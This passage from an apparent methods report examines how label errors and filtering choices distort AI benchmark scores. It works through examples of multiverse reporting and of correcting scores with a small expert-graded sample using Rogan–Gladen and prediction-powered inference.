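Across many such filters, Guo found that the label error rate rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the share of surviving images halves. This rule, fitted to filters built from the 66 classifiers, also predicted the error rates for filters built from two other groups of models, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. It was less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of images. It predicted that 46% of the images missed by all 66 classifiers would be mislabelled, but people judged 67% to be mislabelled. The rule is therefore not reliable enough to calculate the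 exact error rate of a new test, but in both collections, stricter filters left a higher share of wrong labels.

### Two tests that escaped

ImageNet-A shows no increase in label errors, although its builders kept only images that a classifier got wrong. Part of the reason is an unusual rule that limited the classifier to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so it couldn't confuse a picture with anything in the other 800. This made failures rarer for both correctly and wrongly labelled images. In the formula, c and f fall together, and θ hardly changes.

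When Guo applied this rule to ordinary ImageNet images, 24% of the images it kept were mislabelled, compared with the roughly 60% predicted for so strict a filter. With all 1,000 categories allowed, the rule kept three times as many images, and 28% of those were mislabelled, close to the prediction for that case.

The rest of the improvement probably came from people then picking out the clear images by hand. The estimate that 10% of the published labels are wrong is rough because the only annotator couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 images in the sample. Depending on how many of those 60 labels are wrong, the true share is anywhere from 7% to 37%.

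AdVQA is a set of questions about pictures that people wrote to fool an AI model. Its answers were disputed less often than those in VQA v2, an ordinary collection of such questions, although Guo expected them to be unusually contentious. Fewer than half of ten annotators agreed on an answer for 10.5% of AdVQA questions, compared with 19.2% of all VQA v2 questions and 66% of the VQA v2 questions that six AI models all failed.

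The likely explanation is that AdVQA's builders kept only questions that at least two other people judged answerable from the picture. This explanation remains a plausible guess, because Guo proposed it after seeing the result and AdVQA also uses different pictures and questions.

Both cases suggest that builders can select difficult items and then have people check the labels. Guo tried this with 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified. A separate group of 36 models labelled 22% of them correctly. Guo then kept only the 444 images for which both relabelings confirmed the label and found no other object. The same 36 models scored 44% on these, still far below their 79% on ImageNet as a whole.

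The checked set was also easier than the unchecked one, with model accuracy rising from 22% to 44%. Guo's figures imply that the models were right on roughly 30% of the correctly labelled images among the 5,735, so removing the wrong labels accounts for the rise from 22% to 30%. The rest of the rise came from keeping only 444 of more than 3,000 correctly labelled images. Some of that may be further cleaning, since the relabelings often disagree and pictures of several objects are ambiguous, but the 444 images may also be easier to recognise.

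*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in less common languages, also selected for difficulty, dropping most of the tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts. It then used 5,688 recorded attempts by AI models to look for faults in the remaining 237 tasks, repaired them where possible, and excluded 35 tasks.

### Checking what a filter removed

Evaluators can look for signs that a filter has made a test easier, which it doesn't necessarily do. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) did this for a test of automatic judges. The test consists of pairs of customer-service conversations, one of which should be better. To create a pair, the researchers had an AI agent handle the same request twice, with instructions to behave better one time than the other, for instance warmly instead of coldly. They labelled the conversation with the better instructions as the better one. But agents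 don't always follow instructions, so some labels were wrong. The researchers therefore had two AI models compare the conversations without seeing the instructions, and kept a pair only if both models agreed with the label.

Six people then judged a sample of 150 pairs, with three people judging each pair. Before filtering, the label matched the majority of the three on 73.3% of the pairs. The filter kept 104 pairs, and the label matched the majority on 84.6% of those. The filter didn't use the people's judgements, so the improvement isn't circular, whereas it can be when evaluators filter graders by agreement.

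The people had also rated their confidence in each choice, from 0 for a guess to 2 for certainty. Average confidence rose only from 1.49 to 1.51 after filtering, and it should have risen noticeably more if the filter had kept only the obvious pairs. Agreement among the three people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, also hardly rose, from 0.35 to 0.38. The filter apparently removed wrong labels without removing most of the difficult choices.

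Chang and colleagues' sample was too small to rule out a difference in confidence of less than about 0.2 between the pairs they kept and those they removed. The filter also kept 84% of the pairs about friendliness but only 52% of those about clear communication. Before filtering, the labels had matched people's judgements on 90% of the friendliness pairs and 62% of the communication pairs. The resulting shift towards friendliness pairs explains little of the improvement, though. If friendliness, clarity and solving the customer's problem count equally after filtering, the labels still match on 83.8% of pairs.

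Further filtering can remove more good labels than bad ones. The first AI model removed 36 pairs, and people agreed with the label on 14 of them, so most of the removals were justified. The second model removed ten more, but people had agreed with the label on eight of those.

Evaluators without confidence ratings can at least compare the items before and after filtering. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) dropped 1,161 of 8,800 questions about blame and responsibility because two experts had labeled them differently. A check of the mix of topics and labels found that the broad composition stayed similar but the label frequencies changed. This comparison takes little work, but it only covers recorded features, and difficulty often isn't recorded.

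The effect of dropping items is also easily mistaken for the effect of correcting labels. An early version of Guo's analysis of ImageNet-Hard reported that corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by 2.7 points. But the original score included 697 images that showed none of ImageNet's categories, and the corrected score left them out. Leaving them out accounted for about 1.7 of the 2.7 points. When both scores covered the same images, correcting the labels raised accuracy by only one point.

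Repairing disputed items avoids the problem because the test keeps the same questions. In their review of six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues removed faulty questions from four, so the scores before and after cover different sets of questions. For the other two, their physicists corrected the solution or added a missing assumption wherever they could. Repairing a question takes much more work than dropping it, because someone has to find the right answer. If no one can, the evaluator can report the score with and without the disputed items.

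## Reporting results across filter settings

An evaluator who reports a score with and without disputed items has to decide how many graders must object for an item to count as disputed, for example one in five or two in five. The evaluator also chooses which graders to remove and how to combine the remaining labels. A filter setting is one full set of these choices, including the thresholds for removing graders and items. Three ways to remove graders, three ways to drop items and two ways to combine labels make 18 filter settings, and the same original labels can give a different score in each.

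### Three scores from the same marks

Suppose a chatbot answers 5,000 easy questions and 5,000 hard ones. It gets 4,900 of the easy questions (98%) and 4,000 of the hard ones (80%) right, so its true accuracy is 89%. Five graders mark every answer. Each grader is correct 95% of the time on easy questions and 65% of the time on hard ones, and their mistakes are independent. The evaluator keeps all five graders, takes the majority label and varies only the item filter.

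**When every answer is kept**, the majority label is correct for 99.9% of the easy answers and 76.5% of the hard ones. It marks 4,894 easy answers as right. Among the hard answers, it marks as right about 76.5% of the 4,000 that are right and 23.5% of the 1,000 that are wrong, for a total of 3,295. The measured accuracy is 8,189 / 10,000 = 81.9%.

**Keep answers on which at least four graders agree.** For a hard answer, the chances that at least four graders are correct and that at least four are wrong are

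0.65⁵ + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 = 0.4284

0.35⁵ + 5 × 0.35⁴ × 0.65 = 0.0540

The filter therefore keeps 48.2% of the hard answers, or 2,412. Of these, 4,000 × 0.4284 + 1,000 × 0.0540 = 1,768 have the label "right". By the same calculation, the filter keeps 4,887 answers from the easy half, of which 4,789 have the label "right". The measured accuracy is (1,768 + 4,789) / (2,412 + 4,887) = 89.8%.

Keeping only the answers on which all five graders agree retains 77.4% of the easy answers (0.95⁵) and 12.1% of the hard ones (0.65⁵ + 0.35⁵). The measured accuracy is then 95.2%.

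| Answers kept | Easy | Hard | Share of all answers | Marked right | Measured accuracy | True accuracy on the kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 8,189 | 81.9% | 89.0% |
| At least four graders agree | 4,887 | 2,412 | 73% | 6,557 | 89.8% | 92.1% |
| All five agree | 3,869 | 606 | 45% | 4,261 | 95.2% | 95.6% |

With the four-of-five filter, the measured accuracy is within a point of the true 89.0%, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The disputed answers it drops are mostly hard ones, so the chatbot's true accuracy rises from 89.0% on all answers to 92.1% on those that remain. Wrong labels among the remaining answers then lower the measured accuracy to 89.8%.

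With a different chatbot, the errors don't cancel. If it were right on 60% of the hard questions, its true accuracy would be 79%, but its measured accuracy with the same filter and graders would be 84.7%. If it were right on 95% of them, its true accuracy would be 96.5% and its measured accuracy would be 93.7%. So the measured accuracy can be almost six points too high or almost three points too low, depending on the true accuracy the evaluator is trying to measure.

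The true score is 89%, but the measured score rises from 82% to 90% to 95% as the labels get cleaner. An evaluator who doesn't know the true score could mistake this rise for steady progress towards it and publish the 95% figure.

Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for how the choice of filter changes the score. If the test had 1,000 answers instead of 10,000, the usual 95% intervals would be about 79.5% to 84.3% for all answers, 87.6% to 92.0% for the four-of-five filter, and 93.2% to 97.2% for unanimous answers. No two of these intervals overlap, although all three describe the same chatbot and come from the same marks.

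### What to publish

Every report should include the result with no filters, using a plain majority vote as the aggregation rule. This score depends on the fewest choices, and without it readers can't tell how much the filters changed the result. It is worth publishing for these reasons even though it is the least accurate of the three scores in the example.

The evaluator then fixes a main setting before seeing any model's score. An evaluator who tries 18 settings first can usually find a plausible reason to choose the most convenient one. A small pilot batch can help set the thresholds, as long as its items stay out of the final score. If the score is meant to describe all the questions, the main setting should keep all the items, because dropping the disputed ones changes what the score measures. The evaluator can collect more labels instead. With 15 graders on each hard answer, the majority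 vote in the example would give 85.5% instead of 81.9%, at twice the total cost.

Fixing a filter setting in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing one that gives a convenient result, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on the setting. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares a researcher's decisions to a branching tree and points out that a preregistered plan still leads to a single leaf. The evaluator therefore also needs to report a grid of scores, one for each reasonable combination of filters and aggregation rule. If an automatic judge supplies the labels, the grid should also vary the judge. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which reran a text-analysis study with many methods, found that replacing one language model with another could change the estimates.

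For each setting, the report should give the number of graders, labels and items that remain. The share of items kept limits how wrong a filtered score can be as a description of the whole test. The four-of-five filter kept 73% of the answers and marked 89.8% of those right, which is 65.6% of all answers. If every dropped answer was wrong, the accuracy on the full set would be about 66%, and if every dropped answer was right, about 93%. For unanimous answers the same calculation gives 43% to 98%, a range so wide that the 95.2% says little about the full set. (Both ranges assume that the remaining labels are correct, so they are too narrow if anything.)

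How the models rank under each filter setting also matters, because many readers only want to know which model is better. When people grade each model's answers directly, an item filter can drop a question for one model and keep it for another. A fair comparison uses only the questions kept for both models, and the report should include the number of such questions.

### Intervals for items and graders

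A confidence interval usually answers the question of how much the score might change with a different sample of questions. But a different group of graders would change it too, because some people are stricter than others. If the two sources of variation are independent, then roughly

standard error = √(item error² + grader error²)

Suppose the score is the average share of answers that five graders accept. The choice of questions contributes a standard error of 1.3 points, and graders' acceptance rates typically differ from the average by five points. The choice of graders then contributes 5 / √5 = 2.2 points, and the combined standard error is 2.6. The 95% interval is about five points on either side, twice as wide as an interval that includes only the error from the choice of questions. Ten times as many questions would narrow it only to 4.5 points on either side, so narrowing it much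 would require more graders.

For anything more complicated than an average, evaluators can use the bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, until they have as many as the test contains, and then recompute the score. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *From Small to Large* uses this method to compare medical scores, with 10,000 resamples. It keeps all the models' results on a question together, which is the right way to compare models that answered the same questions. It also holds the answer key fixed, so its intervals don't account for the different keys that other question writers might have written.

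For the interval to reflect variation among graders, the evaluator also draws graders at random, with replacement, and reruns every filter on each draw. This works reasonably well with hundreds of graders. With five, 96% of the draws include the same grader more than once, and because a grader always agrees with their own copy, a filter based on agreement will keep too many items. A team this small can instead leave out one grader at a time and publish the five resulting scores. These scores show whether the result depends on one person, though they don't give a proper interval.

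### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Psychologists developed the idea of reporting a grid of results after many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers make a series of choices when they clean a dataset, and *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) describes these choices as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed carrying out every reasonable combination of such choices and showing all the results. It called the collection of possible datasets a multiverse. The analysis is meant to show how fragile a finding is and which choices it depends on.

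Their example was a 2013 study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, which reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affected religious belief differently in single women and women in relationships. In the first of its two samples, with 275 women, the p-value was 0.012. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05.)

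Steegen and colleagues listed five choices behind that figure and took the alternatives, where possible, from the original researchers' other papers. The alternatives were five ways to divide the cycle into more and less fertile days, two ways to estimate when the next period would begin, three ways to classify relationships, three rules about irregular cycles and two about women unsure of their dates. The women could answer that they were "dating or involved with only one partner", which could mean single or in a relationship. A researcher could count women who gave this answer as single, count them as in a relationship, or leave them out. An evaluator has much the same options for an answer that is partly right.

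The choices give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent, leaving 120. (Filter settings can also be inconsistent, such as requiring four of five graders to agree when the grader filter has left only three.) Only seven of the 120 datasets gave a significant result, and we would expect about six if there were no effect. This comparison isn't a formal test, because the datasets consist largely of the same women, but a reader who had seen all 120 results would have had much less confidence in the published one.

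*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* brought the method to AI research in 2022. In one case study, it found that claims about which training algorithm works better depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model.

A grid with hundreds of cells is hard to read as a table. Specification-curve analysis, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published in 2020, instead plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with a column of marks under each point showing which options produced it. If all the scores at the high end have a mark in the row for "unanimous items only", readers can see at once that this filter is responsible. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) draws such curves for a set of published studies, dividing each estimate by the published one, and marks the three choices that most often overturned the result.

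The method also provides a p-value for the curve as a whole. This p-value is of little use for a single accuracy, which nobody doubts is above zero, but an evaluator could adapt it to compare two models. A program would decide at random, for each question, whether to swap the two models' answers along with their labels, and would then rerun all 18 settings. If one model leads in 17 of the real settings, the evaluator counts how often repeated random swaps give either model a lead in at least 17. This accounts for the overlap between settings, which all use the same marks.

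### When every setting is wrong in the same way

A result that holds at every filter setting can still be false. Call the chatbot from the worked example P, and suppose a second chatbot, Q, answers 92% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones correctly. Q's true accuracy is 91%, two points above P's. The same five graders mark both chatbots' answers.

| Answers kept | P | Q | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
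| True accuracy, all answers | 89.0% | 91.0% | −2.0 |
| Measured, all answers | 81.9% | 81.5% | 0.3 |
| Measured, at least four graders agree | 89.8% | 88.4% | 1.5 |
| Measured, all five agree | 95.2% | 91.3% | 3.9 |

P leads in all three settings, and its lead grows as the labels get cleaner, because P is stronger on questions that graders can judge. Grading errors barely reduce its six-point lead on easy questions, but they shrink Q's ten-point lead on hard questions to 5.3 points. Item filters increase this bias toward P by removing most of the hard questions. Adding more agreement filters would tend to produce the same bias, because the information about hard answers is poor under all of them.

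So the settings that agree aren't independent pieces of evidence. Gelman, who helped propose multiverse analysis, makes a similar point with Rohrer and Hullman in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* They warn that readers tend to take the most frequent result for the most probable one, although the analyses depend on each other and aren't equally likely to be correct. They consider the multiverse a valuable tool, mainly for reflection and criticism, but advise against taking it too seriously.

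Rohrer and colleagues also discuss grids that mix analyses of different research questions. They cite Auspurg's critique of a study that found large variation across its analyses. Many of those analyses did not fit the one precise research question Auspurg settled on, and they had produced much of the variation. Item filters raise the same problem, because accuracy on all answers and accuracy on undisputed answers are different quantities, and there is no reason for them to match. A clearer layout would have one block for settings that keep all items and another for settings that drop some. Variation within the first block reflects uncertainty about one quantity, while differences between the blocks partly reflect the removal of harder questions.

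Results can also depend on who decides which settings are reasonable. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute in which one team ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that any link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being was small. Another team objected to some of the choices, ran its own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative link for girls who used social media. An evaluator could similarly influence a grid of filter settings by including many that favour one model and few that don't. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) suggests crowdsourcing the grid as a more principled approach. For a comparison of AI models, contributors might include the developers of the lower-scoring models.

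### What evaluators report now

Few evaluations report this much. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people had judged long texts written by AI. Only 6% mentioned filtering the data, for instance with attention checks, and 22% mentioned any procedure to ensure the quality of the labels. Statistical measures such as confidence intervals appeared in 9%. The number of graders was missing from 23%, and the number of items from 15%.

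The other 94% of papers didn't necessarily use bad labels. Many relied on experts, students or the researchers themselves, who need attention checks less than anonymous crowd workers do. Some researchers probably filtered their data without saying so, which is worse for readers than not filtering. The 6% figure is also approximate, since in a trial on five papers, the people who read them matched the lead researchers' verdicts on only 81% of yes-or-no questions. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however incomplete, which makes the overall picture look better than it is. The quality procedures they counted included keeping only the items on which all graders agreed, the filter that raised 89% to 95% in the worked example.

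Two medical studies from November 2026 reran their results without suspect questions. One is *From Small to Large*, in which a second review upheld an AI auditor's objections to 125 questions. The main results use all 3,076 questions, and a supplement gives the effect of removing the 125. All twelve models gained two to three points, and their order stayed the same except for a tie between DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both had scored 86.83%, and without the 125 questions they scored 89.87% and 89.56%, respectively.

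This is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it seems. All twelve models had failed 65 of the 125 removed questions, and removing a question that everyone failed multiplies every score by the same factor, so it can't change the order. For the two DeepSeek models, this step added 1.9 of the roughly three points they gained. Only the removal of the other 60 questions, about 2% of the total, could change the ranking. The published scores imply that V4 Flash had matched the key on 19 of those and V4 Pro on 28, so the new lead amounts to nine questions, which could easily be chance. The auditor also never looked at 2,464 of the questions, and no doctor has confirmed its objections. The study therefore shows that the ranking holds under one plausible filter, but it might not hold if the key were fully corrected.

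In the other study, *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents answer each medical question separately, read a summary of all three analyses, and vote again. They wanted to know whether disagreement between the agents identifies wrong answers that a doctor should check. They measured how often a wrong answer had less agreement behind it than a right one, where 50% is no better than chance. For one model on American licensing questions, this rate fell from 69.2% before consultation to 54.3% after.

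Nguyen and colleagues then excluded 192 of about 12,400 questions as possible label errors. For each, at least 90% of 27 answers from three models were the same option, and that option differed from the key. Without these questions, the fall was slightly larger, from 71.1% to 54.7%, and no result changed direction. The check is useful but mild because it removed only 1.6% of the questions, which were chosen by the models' own agreement, and it tested a claim about agreement rather than a ranking of models.

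Another of their checks had a much larger effect. Software extracted each agent's vote from its written answer and counted any vote it couldn't find as a disagreement. In a version of the study with three different models, the first program missed about 17% of the votes after the consultation. By its count, the agents were unanimous on 48.6% of questions after consulting, compared with 78.9% under a better reading of the same texts. The main conclusion held under both readings, since agreement became a worse guide to errors after the consultation, but the estimate of how often AI agents reach a consensus changed greatly.

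### The case for one headline number

Most users of a test score will look at only one number. A buyer comparing ten models across 18 settings faces 180 scores, and Rohrer and colleagues doubt that readers can make sense of hundreds of loosely organised results. Reporting every setting can even make selective reporting easier. If the evaluator doesn't say which setting is the main one, each company can advertise the score from the setting where its own model does best and truthfully say that the score comes from an independent test. A leaderboard also needs to apply the same filtering rule to every model, or its scores aren't comparable.

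These are good reasons to have a main setting, but not to hide the others. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, without learning that the benchmark has faulty tasks or that OpenAI no longer recommends it. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed and how much uncertainty remains, with a second score wherever one part of the test is cleaner than the rest. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and published the share of broken tasks but not the verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't rescore models on the tasks that passed the audit.

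The extra information needn't take up much space. For the chatbot in the worked example, a leaderboard could print "81.9% on all answers; 81.9% to 95.2% across three item filters" and link to the full grid. Readers would need to know that this range isn't a confidence interval and that the true value may lie outside it. Even so, the range would show a buyer that the choice of filter can change the score by far more than the one-point lead of the next model on the list.

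Ganhotra would hold companies' private tests to the same standard. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, but didn't disclose how it had built or checked the test. A company has a legitimate reason to keep its questions secret, because models may memorise published ones, but it could still report how many tasks it removed and what both models scored before and after the removal.

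## Correcting the score with a small trusted sample

An evaluator can correct a score without identifying which labels are wrong if they know how often the graders make each kind of mistake. To estimate these error rates, the evaluator has experts grade a small random subset of the answers, called the trusted sample, much more carefully.

### Reversing the graders' mistakes

The earlier formula for measured accuracy was m = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)·a, where a is the true accuracy and s and t are the shares of right and wrong answers that graders mark correctly. Subtracting 1 − t from both sides and dividing by s + t − 1 gives

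a = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For one worker in the running example, s and t are both 0.8, and chatbot A's measured accuracy is 74%. The corrected accuracy is (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.6 = 90%, which is the true figure. The same formula corrects chatbot B's 71% to 85%.

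In practice the evaluator has to estimate s and t from the trusted sample, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to automatic judges and give its approximate variance:

[m(1 − m)/n + a²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − a)²·t(1 − t)/n₀] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers with cheap labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the trusted sample. Suppose experts and the worker both grade another 200 of A's answers, and the experts find 180 right and 20 wrong. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.000192, 0.000720 and 0.000080. Dividing the square root of their sum by 0.6 gives a standard error of about 5.3 points. The 95% interval runs from about 80% to just over 100%, and Lee and colleagues would cut it off at 100%.

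That is a poor result, because the evaluator could have ignored the worker and used only the experts' labels. The experts found 180 of 200 answers right, which also gives 90%, with a standard error of only 2.1 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the trusted labels alone, assuming unlimited cheap labels. If s and t are equal, the correction never wins with graders who are less than 85% accurate, whatever the model's true accuracy. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, their formula requires graders who are about 93% accurate. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

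### When the correction breaks down

Dividing by s + t − 1 magnifies any chance error in the measured accuracy. For the worker in the example, a one-point error becomes 1.7 points. For the graders of entrance-exam problems in the study by Palod and colleagues, s + t − 1 was about 0.08, so a one-point error becomes 12.5 points. Even if the evaluator knew these graders' s and t exactly, a corrected accuracy based on 1,000 marks would have a standard error of about 19 points.

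The corrected accuracy can also fall below 0% or above 100%. A chatbot that is always wrong should have a measured accuracy of 1 − t, and one that is always right should have a measured accuracy of s. A measured accuracy outside this range gives an impossible corrected accuracy. With s and t at 0.8, for example, 82% is corrected to 103%. This can happen by chance or because the estimates of s and t are wrong.

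*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items recommended by AI models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the trusted sample contained only three recommendations from outside the catalogue, far too few to measure how well the judge recognised them. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero, and the researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

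Some evaluators replace impossible corrected values with the nearest possible one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. In the trusted sample, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Since it wrongly called 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar, the corrected share would be negative whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, and the researchers set those shares to zero. This is sensible for a single figure, but an average of many such figures will be too high, because the rule raises negative estimates without lowering any that are too high.

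Adjusting the formula doesn't help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. For that batch, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the defect rate is zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates. For batches where the judge did flag something, the paper gives a rough, illustrative estimate that the true rate was three to six times the flagged rate. The estimate is rough because the correction needs s, t and m for the same kind of item, but the paper measured the share of defect patterns the judge caught, while the flagged rate counted individual turns in a conversation.

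### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need s and t. The evaluator averages the cheap labels on all answers, then adds the average difference between trusted and cheap labels on the trusted sample:

corrected accuracy = average cheap label + average of (trusted label − cheap label)

Suppose the cheap labels are now the majority votes of all five workers, which give chatbot A a measured accuracy of 85.4% on 1,000 answers. Experts grade another 200 answers and find 180 right. The workers' majority rejected ten of those 180 and accepted one of the 20 wrong ones, so it accepted 171 of the 200. The average difference between the expert and majority labels is (180 − 171) / 200 = 4.5 percentage points, and the corrected accuracy is 85.4% + 4.5% = 89.9%.

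The interval has to reflect chance in both samples. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance, which is easy to compute here:

- The cheap labels contribute 0.854 × 0.146 / 1,000 = 0.000125.
- The differences are 1 for ten answers, −1 for one answer and 0 for the rest. Their variance is 11/200 − 0.045² = 0.053, and dividing by 200 gives 0.000265.

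The sum is 0.000390, so the standard error is 2.0 points and the 95% interval runs from 86.0% to 93.8%. The 200 expert verdicts alone would give an interval of 85.8% to 94.2%, which is only slightly wider.

A refinement called PPI++ gets more out of the same data by deciding how far to rely on the cheap labels:

corrected accuracy = average trusted label + λ × (average cheap label on the 1,000 answers − average cheap label on the trusted sample)

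With λ = 1, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0, it ignores the crowdsourced labels. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. In this example, λ is about 0.54. The estimate is still 89.9%, but the interval narrows to about three percentage points on either side.

The table gives chatbot A's standard errors, in percentage points, calculated from Chen and colleagues' formulas for 1,000 answers with cheap labels and 200 with trusted labels.

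| Method | Cheap labels from one worker | Cheap labels from a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sample alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ is the only method in the table that improves on the trusted sample alone with either kind of cheap label. Matching its 1.5 points with expert verdicts alone would take about 375 verdicts instead of 200. With a single worker's marks, though, PPI++ saves very few expert verdicts.

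### Why the trusted sample must be random

Having the experts check only the answers on which the workers disagreed would catch most of the errors, but it wouldn't show how far off the labels are on the other answers. The five workers split three to two on about a quarter of chatbot A's answers, and on those the majority label is 16 points too low on average. Adding 16 points to the overall score of 85.4% would give an impossible 101%.

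An evaluator can still check more of the disputed answers than of the others, as long as the evaluator picks answers at random within each group and weights each group by its size. The disputed quarter then adds 4.1 points to the score and the rest adds about half a point, bringing the score to 90%.

Adding back the average error can also give the wrong score when the trusted sample comes from somewhere else, such as an earlier test or another chatbot. Suppose experts have graded only chatbot B's answers, and one worker's marks on those are 14 points too low. Adding 14 points to chatbot A's 74% gives 88%, which is too low because A has fewer wrong answers than B for the worker to accept. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 90%, because s and t are the same for both chatbots in the example. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer it when the trusted sample has a different share of right answers. An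 evaluator who can draw a random sample from the answers being scored should use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful when that isn't possible.

### When the experts are wrong too

All these methods treat the experts' labels as the truth. If the experts are 95% accurate, they will accept 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86% of chatbot A's answers. With a random sample, both corrections will then lead to 86%, which is barely closer to the true 90% than the workers' majority vote. A larger trusted sample will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

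An evaluator who knows the experts' error rates can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula a second time: (0.86 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.9 = 90%. But measuring those error rates requires even better labels for at least some answers. If a confident tone misleads both the experts and the workers, comparing their labels will not reveal it.

Experts can also repeat the errors they are supposed to correct if they see the existing labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the AI judge's verdict on the labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls human labels towards the verdict. The judge then looks more accurate than it is, and the correction is too small. Hiding the cheap labels from the experts avoids this at no extra expense.

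### Correcting an automatic judge

An AI judge can label as many answers as the evaluator likes, so the trusted sample soon becomes the main limit on precision. If a judge made errors at the same rates as a majority vote of five workers, unlimited labels from it would reduce the standard error of PPI++ only from 1.5 points to 1.4.

Correction still matters because a large number of uncorrected labels gives a precise but wrong estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, while corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. On real Chatbot Arena votes, their corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

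Comparing two models is riskier. With Rogan–Gladen, an evaluator can save expert time by measuring s and t once and reusing them for every new model, but the worker's accuracy may differ between models. Suppose again that chatbot B writes more confidently and the worker catches only half of its wrong answers, so that B scores 75.5% and A scores 74%. Correcting both scores with s = t = 0.8 gives 92.5% for B and 90% for A, which widens B's false lead from 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

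*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. Two AI judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mathematics and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the true difference between the models was known. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

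| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared s and t | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate s and t | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate trusted samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma is the better model but appears to be far behind Qwen, and using the same s and t for both models makes this error much worse. The judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers, where s + t − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ correctly puts Gemma ahead but exaggerates its lead. Because the judge is so poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the trusted sample, which may by chance have contained questions that suited Gemma.

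Fiedler recommends publishing s, t and s + t − 1 for each model, with intervals, and not using shared values when the models' own values clearly differ. This would have clearly warned evaluators against a shared correction in biology, but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in s + t − 1 included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a false nine-point lead in mathematics. An evaluator comparing two models with close scores should therefore collect a trusted sample from each.

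### A Bayesian correction for win rates

The same formula works for win rates, where s is the chance that the judge agrees when people prefer model X, and t is the chance that it agrees when they prefer model Y. Gao and colleagues account for the uncertainty in the calculation with a method called Bayesian Win Rate Sampling.

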